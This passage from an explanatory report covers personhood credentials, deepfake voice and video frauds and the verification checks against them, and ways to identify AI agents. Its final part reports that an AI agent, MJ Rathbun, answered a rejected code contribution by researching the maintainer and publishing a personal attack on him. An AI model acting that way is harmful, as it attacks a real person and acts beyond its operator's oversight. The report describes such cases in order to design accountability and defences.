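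The work paid organisers well. A member typically earned $14 for about 15 minutes. Ohlhaver and colleagues put Indonesia's median wage at $0.72 an hour, so an organiser there could pay a member 18 cents for those 15 minutes and keep up to $13.82. In December 2020, one Russian organiser told Idena's team that more than 500 people were taking part. Another organiser, in Indonesia, had over 1,400 paid accounts.

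In March 2021 Idena let accounts join openly declared pools, partly to bring the hidden groups into view. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. With minor exceptions, all of them showed signs that one person was operating many accounts, such as simultaneous transfers from different accounts and rewards that flowed to the organiser's wallet. Some pools also sent money to each other, and counting each linked group as one entity reduced the total from 31 to 23.

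By May 2022 these 23 entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts, or roughly 6,000, and distributed about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Members who ran their own accounts had fallen from 62% to 27% of the network in less than a year, but they kept about 89% of the votes because each pool had one vote regardless of its size.

Public transaction records can show that one person operates many accounts, but not whether the members agreed to it. Some may have knowingly let someone else do a chore for them. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most didn't understand what they were giving up, because the organisers hardly advertised and almost nobody complained about a broken deal. The inference is plausible but indirect. One Egyptian organiser shared a video of children solving puzzles, but it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought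 it was a game. Ohlhaver's coauthors Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both own its currency, but that would give them more reason to play down the problem than to exaggerate it.

Idena's regular checks did not prevent any of this, because the original holder of each account was paid a wage to turn up every time. Idena may be an extreme case because it paid people for each check. A credential that earned its holder nothing would attract fewer organisers until websites made it worth renting.

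### Wallets and driving licences

A state-backed credential would spare people a new scan. The EU's identity wallets are due only this month, so they have no track record as proof of personhood. Websites could recognise anyone who showed them an ordinary wallet, and the tokens Porcelli designed to prevent this are only a proposal. The wallets would also exclude people who live outside the EU or lack a suitable phone, which is a serious limitation for a forum with members worldwide.

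Many US states issue mobile driving licences, which put a signed copy of the licence on the holder's phone. The holder can disclose a single fact, such as being over 21. But as with an ordinary wallet, websites can recognise a signed copy that never changes. The state can instead issue a batch of single-use copies, but then a website can't tell whether a visitor already has an account.

### Reddit after the Zurich experiment

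In May 2025, soon after Reddit users learned of the University of Zurich's secret bots, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check whether users were human. He assured them that the company did not want to know their names.

A simple check that users are human would not have stopped that experiment, because the researchers could have passed it for each account before letting the model write. A limit of one account per person would have forced them to recruit a helper for every extra account, which would have been harder to keep secret. But many Redditors keep separate accounts for good reasons, such as asking about an illness, and a strict limit would prevent them from doing so.

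### What users expect and fear

Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, interviewed 23 people, mostly in the US and Europe, for 90 minutes each. Most had a degree and worked or had trained in technology, so the general public probably understands these credentials less well.

Some participants hoped to benefit from personhood credentials. A woman who earned money from online surveys suspected that bots were taking her places, and a gamer was tired of playing against them. Others worried about the power of the issuers. One participant feared that showing an employer only a personhood credential would still reveal other information, such as a criminal record. A well-designed credential would not do this, but the participant had no way to check, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can keep such information hidden, are hard to explain to job applicants.

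Another participant had heard of World ID and guessed that the company kept something from the scan if it could recognise her later. Her guess was right, since World's partners keep fragments of the codes. She preferred email because she knew what an email provider kept. She also lived too far from an Orb for a visit to be practical.

Participants generally preferred to prove their personhood with government documents, except for social media and AI chatbots. For chatbots, a phone number was the most popular choice, followed by an iris scan. Enrolling with a phone number is easy, but a person with several numbers can easily enrol more than once. For financial services, many participants wanted to enrol in person, as they had when they opened a bank account. They also suggested repeated biometric checks so that nobody else could use their credential. Such checks would help against thieves,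 but Idena's experience suggests they would do little against a holder who cooperates with the person using the credential.

People worried less about losing a credential than they perhaps should have. Ide and Sharma also read app-store reviews of BrightID, in which members vouch for each other. One reviewer complained that people who had not set up a recovery method could only open a new account, which "defeats the purpose of the app".

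### Which predictions came true

The most clearly confirmed prediction is that attackers would hire real people. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford warned that someone could recruit online gig workers to pass Idena's tests under central direction. The Russian organiser's admission came within weeks. Reports of people selling World IDs go back to 2023, but they don't reliably show how large the market is. Outsiders could count Idena's hired accounts because its payments were public. A system that hides which accounts belong to the same person also hides which accounts an organiser controls, so the lack of evidence about World is only mildly reassuring.

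Some people have also been excluded, mostly because Orbs are scarce or regulators have stopped their use. Some early evidence supports the fear that a voluntary credential would become compulsory. World offers to put Orbs in the offices of Zoom's business customers, and everyone in a meeting can see who has the badge. An employee whose colleagues all have the badge may find it hard to refuse the scan.

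AI did not defeat Idena's puzzles during the study period, despite the fears of Siddarth and colleagues, but that period ended before ChatGPT existed. The German reprimand was for careless storage of iris codes and included no allegation that anyone had stolen them. The prediction that a government might silence critics by revoking their credentials remains untested, because no large forum yet depends on credentials that a state can revoke.

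## How can you check that a voice or face belongs to the person you know?

A father whose daughter calls in tears needs to know that the caller is his daughter, not just that the caller is human. A personhood credential would not help him, because it leaves out the holder's name and a fraudster could have one too. Detecting AI would not identify the caller either. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) separates whether a recording is artificial from whose voice it resembles, and neither fact shows who is speaking. A human mimic would pass an AI detector, and a daughter who has lost her voice to illness might fail it if she spoke through a synthetic copy.

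### The video call that cost Arup $25 million

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a confidential transaction. *How a deepfake CFO scammed a company out of $25M*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the employee was suspicious until a video call, where the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee then sent about HK$200 million in 15 transfers.

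The call was a recording. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature, police believe the fraudsters made it from public video and audio of the finance chief. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. A police officer told reporters that everyone on the call except the victim was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

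The employee had checked whether these people looked and sounded right, but not whether the finance chief had asked for the money. A call to the finance chief's usual number before the first transfer would almost certainly have stopped the fraud. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that nobody had compromised the company's systems, so its phone directory was presumably still reliable. Checking with head office later exposed the fraud, but the money had already gone.

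Asking a question would also have worked, since a recording can't answer. But a police inspector explains in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that employees rarely interrupt their superiors, and the fraudsters claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders. In May 2024 an employee of another Hong Kong company spent nearly 30 minutes in a faked video conference and lost the company almost HK$4 million.

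### A voice the victim knew

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message, seemingly from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas deal. A lawyer then phoned to confirm the request. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on *Corriere della Sera*, reports that the chairman knew this lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails apparently from the law firm supplied the account details, and Fideuram sent €95 million abroad. More than half came back, but about €36 million is still missing, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

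The chairman did get a second opinion, through a different channel and from someone he knew, but it was worthless because the fraudsters had arranged it. He needed to call the lawyer or the chief executive himself, on a number he already had, because the check has to reach the person being impersonated. A call from Fideuram's finance department to the chairman would not have helped, since he really had given the order.

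US prosecutors say another group used the same trick on thousands of companies. In November 2026 they announced charges against three people over the theft of about $129 million. The group allegedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, then told the employee to contact an outside lawyer, whom they also impersonated (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes a script for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement. The fake lawyer would reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet, which discouraged the employee from asking a colleague.

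Americans told the FBI they lost $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older people. Investment scams took most of that. Calls from a supposed relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million (SecureWorld's *FBI*), and business email compromise, which includes fake orders from a boss, for just over $30 million (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

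These figures are probably too low, as the FBI acknowledges, because victims often don't know that a fraudster used AI. Arup alone lost almost as much as the figure for all US businesses. But the FBI puts total losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, so even if the true AI figure were ten times higher, 90% of the money would have gone to fraudsters who did not use AI. A check that exposes any impostor is therefore more useful to a company than one that exposes only clones.

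### How convincing the copies are

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) measured how often listeners mistake a voice clone for the real speaker. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each person. 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were AI-generated.

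The median listener answered "same person" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. So a familiar voice is good evidence that the caller isn't a stranger who sounds similar, but poor evidence that the caller isn't a clone. If the daughter and a clone of her were equally likely to be calling, a matching voice would raise the chance that it was the daughter from 50% to only about 55%.

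Another 300 listeners heard single clips and knew that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds. They also didn't know the speakers. A father might do better with his daughter's voice, although the Fideuram chairman knew the lawyer and was still deceived. Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their judgements more accurate.

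There is less evidence on live video because most experiments use recorded clips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the genuine videos correctly, and they were equally confident about both. During a call, viewers can ask questions, but a live impostor can answer them and blame any visual flaws on a bad connection. People could therefore be better or worse at detecting deepfakes on calls than in recorded clips.

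Software might help during a call. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) presents a prototype designed to detect a computer-generated face by tracking where the other person appears to be looking. Glare on the eyes can interfere with it, and it might misclassify people with a squint as fakes.

### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What an impostor needs to pass |
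|---|---|---|
| Recognising a voice or face | The caller resembles the person | Recordings and a cloning tool |
| Calling back on a known number | Whoever answers controls that number | The person's phone or phone number |
| Code word | The caller knows the word | The word |
| Caller-number authentication | A phone company vouches for the number | An honestly displayed number, or a careless phone company |
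| Liveness check | A live face is on camera | Software that swaps faces in real time |
| Keys exchanged in advance | The caller has the person's device | The device, unlocked |

**Calling back** works because the victim chooses the number. It fails if the caller supplies the number, as in the alleged $129 million fraud. A fraudster can also persuade a phone company to transfer the daughter's number to a new SIM card and then receive the father's call. If nobody answers, the father has learned nothing, and the caller may already have claimed that her phone is broken.

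**A code word** takes even less effort. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, describes a family that agreed on code words after fake emergency calls targeted older people they knew. One neighbour lost $15,000. If the family picks a word at random from a list of 2,000, a fraudster has a one in 2,000 chance of guessing it on the first try, however good the cloned voice is. The family dog's name is a much worse choice because it may be on social media.

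A code word fails once somebody else learns it. A frightened father might give it away by asking the caller, "Is the word marmalade?" Anyone who overhears the word or reads it in a stolen email can use it later, so it is safer for the family to replace it after each use.

**Caller-number authentication** uses digital signatures. US rules have required large phone companies to use one such system, STIR/SHAKEN, since 2021. The daughter's phone company signs a short record of her number, the number she is calling and the time. The father's phone company checks the signature and can mark the number as verified on his screen. The highest of the three attestation levels means that the signing company knows its customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number.

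This makes it harder for a stranger to display the daughter's number, but the signature doesn't verify the voice. A fraudster who calls from their own number gets a valid signature. The phone company can also be wrong. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at the highest level, even though they displayed someone else's number. Barrington and colleagues note that the company received a $1 million fine for transmitting them. STIR/SHAKEN also doesn't cover WhatsApp, where the Fideuram fraud began.

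**A liveness check** tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The Hong Kong police suggest having the caller turn their head and watching for distortions, which would have exposed the Arup recording. This is less reliable against software that swaps faces in real time, because the false face turns with the impostor's head. In one case, the US Department of Justice alleged that managers at a telecommunications company kept a departed employee on the payroll and took the salary, then had an impostor appear with the employee's face when human resources asked for a video call.

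Even a perfect liveness check would show only that a live person was present. To identify that person, software has to compare the face with a stored picture, as World's Zoom product does, and the viewer has to trust that picture. Participants in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* also pointed out that camera-based checks can exclude people who can't see the screen.

**Keys exchanged in advance** give the strongest proof. Suppose the father and daughter meet and let their phones exchange public keys. When she calls, his phone sends hers a random number, and her phone signs it with her secret key, as the school signed its notice. If the signature matches her public key, the caller has the daughter's secret key. Unlike a code word, a recorded signature can't be reused, because the next call will start with a different number.

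Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp already create keys for their users and let two people confirm those keys by comparing a code in person. Encryption alone is not enough, because an impostor's new account also has valid keys. A confirmed key identifies only the phone, so a thief with a daughter's unlocked phone would pass her father's check, and so would the daughter if a kidnapper forced her to call. If a fraudster writes "Hi Dad, I lost my phone, this is my new one" and the father accepts the new key without checking it, the old key no longer protects him.

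### Why a shared secret lasts longer

As AI improves, voices and faces become easier to imitate, and people can't replace either one. The recordings needed to clone them are often already public. After the fraud at Arup, Greig used free software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes. He found it unconvincing, but the tools have improved since. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that people should no longer accept a familiar voice or face as proof of identity.

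A secret does not become easier to guess when imitation improves. If the father and daughter share a random six-digit code, an impostor with one attempt has a one in a million chance of guessing it, however convincing the voice is. But AI can also help fraudsters write messages that trick people into revealing their secrets.

### Strangers and people in a hurry

These checks don't help two people who have never met, because they share no secret and neither has a known number for the other. They need a third party that both already trust. Someone who gets a call from their bank can hang up and dial the number printed on their card. Someone talking to a new match on a dating site has no such number, and a video call shows only that the match can produce the same face as in the profile.

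Even people who have a good way to check who is calling may not use it. Fraudsters create urgency to keep them from checking, and a father who thinks his daughter is in hospital may feel cruel asking for a code word. The real daughter might also be too shaken to remember it, or be calling from a stranger's phone. It helps to make a plan while everyone is calm. For example, the family could agree that nobody sends money until they have spoken to a second relative.

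Companies can take the decision away from the person under pressure. Brinsa reports that the alleged $129 million group tried to get about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank, where an employee authorised a transfer but the back office stopped it. Families don't have a back office, but their banks could hold large payments to new recipients for a few hours, though this would also delay payments in some genuine emergencies.

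## How can an AI agent show whose it is?

Someone who has trouble with an AI agent may have nobody to contact about it. In February 2026 an AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, an open-source charting program, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, turned it down. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's personal website and published a 1,100-word attack that called him weak, defensive and insecure. It was running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. DiResta uses the case in the Noema essay *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* to ask which person is accountable for what an agent does.

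Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, shows that Rathbun was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests software rather than a person at a keyboard. Nobody knew who had started Rathbun, and its comments didn't help, because it mentioned guidance from its operator but also named itself as that operator. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward and prove control by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts.

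Somebody did come forward as the operator, but anonymously. In a later post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh quotes the operator calling the project "a kind of social experiment". The operator said they had mostly sent Rathbun replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

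The operator published on Rathbun's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled it. Their name is still unknown, and nobody can check their story without the agent's full logs. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that Rathbun wrote the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

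Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for such cases in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each identifier belongs to one instance of an AI system, such as a single running agent, much as a registration number belongs to one aeroplane rather than to every Boeing 747. The identifier would link to information about the system's developer, the deployer who runs it, its safety certificates and any past incidents. Shambaugh could have used one to find out who could be asked to shut Rathbun down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that make payments or contact people.

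An identifier is only as reliable as the information behind it. A company that hosts thousands of agents can keep reliable records and risks its reputation if it lies. But Rathbun's operator deployed the agent themselves, so they could have left the identifier out or filled it with false details.

An identifier also doesn't show what a person has allowed an agent to do. Tobin South and colleagues (2025) address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which extends the technology behind "sign in with" buttons. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a mattress from an online shop. The agent would present three linked records: one identifying the customer, one identifying the agent, and one in which the customer authorises the agent to buy one mattress for up to $800 before Friday. If the agent tries to order two, the shop can see that the customer hasn't authorised this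 and refuse the order.

The limits have to be precise enough for software to check. If the customer asks for "something comfortable and not too expensive", a person or program has to turn that into a price limit and a list of products. The agent could still choose a bad mattress for $799 within those limits, and the records would show that the customer had authorised the purchase.

### How Web Bot Auth works

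Companies have begun to use a narrower scheme called Web Bot Auth. Websites used to recognise honest bots mainly by their internet addresses and by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself. Anyone can copy that text, and cloud companies share and reassign internet addresses. Under the draft standard by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the agent instead signs its requests, the messages that software sends to a website to fetch a page or place an order. The mattress purchase would work like this:

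1. **Publication.** The company that runs the agent creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. **Signing.** The agent adds a digital signature to each request. The signature covers at least the shop's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. **Lookup.** The shop's server, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
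4. **Verification.** The server checks the signature and its expiry time. If it can't fetch the key, it should treat the request as unverified rather than as a forgery, since the agent's website may simply be down.
5. **Policy.** The shop decides what to do with a verified agent. It can let the agent in, limit its number of requests, charge it or block it.

If a signature covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute. If a key is stolen, the company that runs the agent can't revoke it. It can only remove the public key from its website, and shops may keep accepting the thief's requests until they refresh their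 copies.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that the sender holds the secret key matching a public key published at a particular web address. If that address belongs to OpenAI, the shop has good reason to believe that the request came from OpenAI's agent. If the shop doesn't know who owns the address, it can tell only that it is dealing with the same party as in earlier requests signed with that key. Rathbun's operator could have registered a domain, published a key there, signed everything and still remained anonymous.

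The signature doesn't show which model is running, what the agent intends, or whether a customer authorised the purchase. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate standard, and they advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new web address. Cloudflare acknowledges in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and it now keeps checking whether verified bots respect websites' stated preferences.

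A missing signature, like a missing watermark, doesn't show that the sender is a person, and operators who want to hide their agents are the least likely to have them sign.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes propose a system in which bots would reveal even less. A website could separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their requests without connecting a request to a particular sender. This would protect the privacy of an agent's user but make it harder to find out whose agent had caused harm.

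### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is in use but isn't yet a standard. Cloudflare published the idea in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that October. The group planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, but it didn't adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September. The charter excludes authenticating the person behind an agent and distinguishing humans from bots that don't use Web Bot Auth.

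Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and that Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its system experimental, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses. Amazon signs the traffic of agents that other companies run on its Bedrock AgentCore service. All these agents share one key, so websites can't tell from the signature which customer's agent is visiting, though Amazon plans separate keys. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for AI agents on the same signing method.

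A website can verify an agent perfectly and still not know who is using it. Thousands of people may use the same company's agent, and if one of them commits fraud, a shop that sees only the agent has to block everyone or no one. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents this as a central problem for websites. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that in November Cloudflare announced a coalition to develop standards for the problem, but didn't name the members.

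Cloudflare's customers can already use a code called a Hashed User ID to act against a single user of a shared agent. To protect privacy, the code would have to differ from site to site, like the pseudonyms in a personhood credential. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it has a commercial interest in persuading websites that they need this kind of control.

### An agent inside the user's own browser

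Signatures work best for agents that run on a company's servers, because the company can guard the secret key and a website's operator can see that the traffic doesn't come from the customer's home. Perplexity's Comet, by contrast, is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

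Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's computer, internet address and login. It might notice unusually fast or regular clicks, but nothing in the requests has to reveal the agent. Comet could sign the requests with a secret key, but the key would be hard to protect in a program on millions of home computers. If every copy used the same key, one user could extract it and imitate all the others. Giving each copy its own key would let websites use it to track the customer.

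### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

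Amazon argued publicly that apps that shop for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to deal with them. Perplexity replied that an assistant acts with its user's permissions and should be indistinguishable from the user. Identification would help stores, which have to deal with the consequences when an agent orders the wrong thing and can't prepare for agents they can't recognise. But Amazon wanted it partly so that it could block a rival's product, and stores may turn away customers whose assistants have to identify themselves.

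Amazon won the first ruling in March 2026, when District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' accounts because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's (Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under a 2016 precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

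The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the judges as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon asked for further review, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

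The court that overturned Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. It limited its decision to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that websites now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The ruling neither requires agents to identify themselves nor gives them a right to hide.

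The ruling may still discourage agents from identifying themselves. The court stressed that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon. An agent on a company's own servers contacts the shop directly, so a court might treat that company more like Power Ventures. The law would then favour agents that run in the user's browser, which are the hardest for websites to recognise.

### How any of this reaches a person

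Websites run these checks automatically and usually don't show users the results. Even if Rathbun had signed every request, Shambaugh would have seen only a profile and some code. To show him who ran the agent, GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work, would have had to verify the signatures, link them to the account and display a label naming the operator. Web Bot Auth covers only web traffic, so it wouldn't help someone an agent phones or emails.

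The EU guidelines on chatbots expect agents that book or buy things to disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. But the underlying duty applies to AI systems that interact with people, and an agent that clicks through an online shop may interact only with software.

DiResta describes an agent that answered messages in one of her WhatsApp groups in place of its owner, who had given it access to his account. Because the messages came from his real account, a check of the account would have found nothing wrong. The agent's writing style differed from his, and when asked, it said it was a bot. The moderator removed it and made the group humans-only, but enforcing that rule still depends on members noticing when another agent joins in.

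People who send out their own agents have more to gain. If a customer's agent spends $2,000 on a mattress, a signed authorisation with an $800 limit would be strong evidence in a dispute with the shop or bank. A Web Bot Auth signature alone would show which company's agent placed the order, but not what the customer had told it to do.

People harmed by an agent need to find someone who can stop it and be held responsible. A personhood credential would show them only that a real person was involved. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and traceable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. GitHub could, for example, require everyone who runs an automated account to register their name, which it would release only under a court order. This would protect honest operators from angry strangers, but anonymous critics who use agents would have to trust GitHub and the courts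 with their names. An operator could still avoid registration by signing the agent up as a human, and GitHub would then have to look for other clues, such as 59 hours of activity without a break for sleep.
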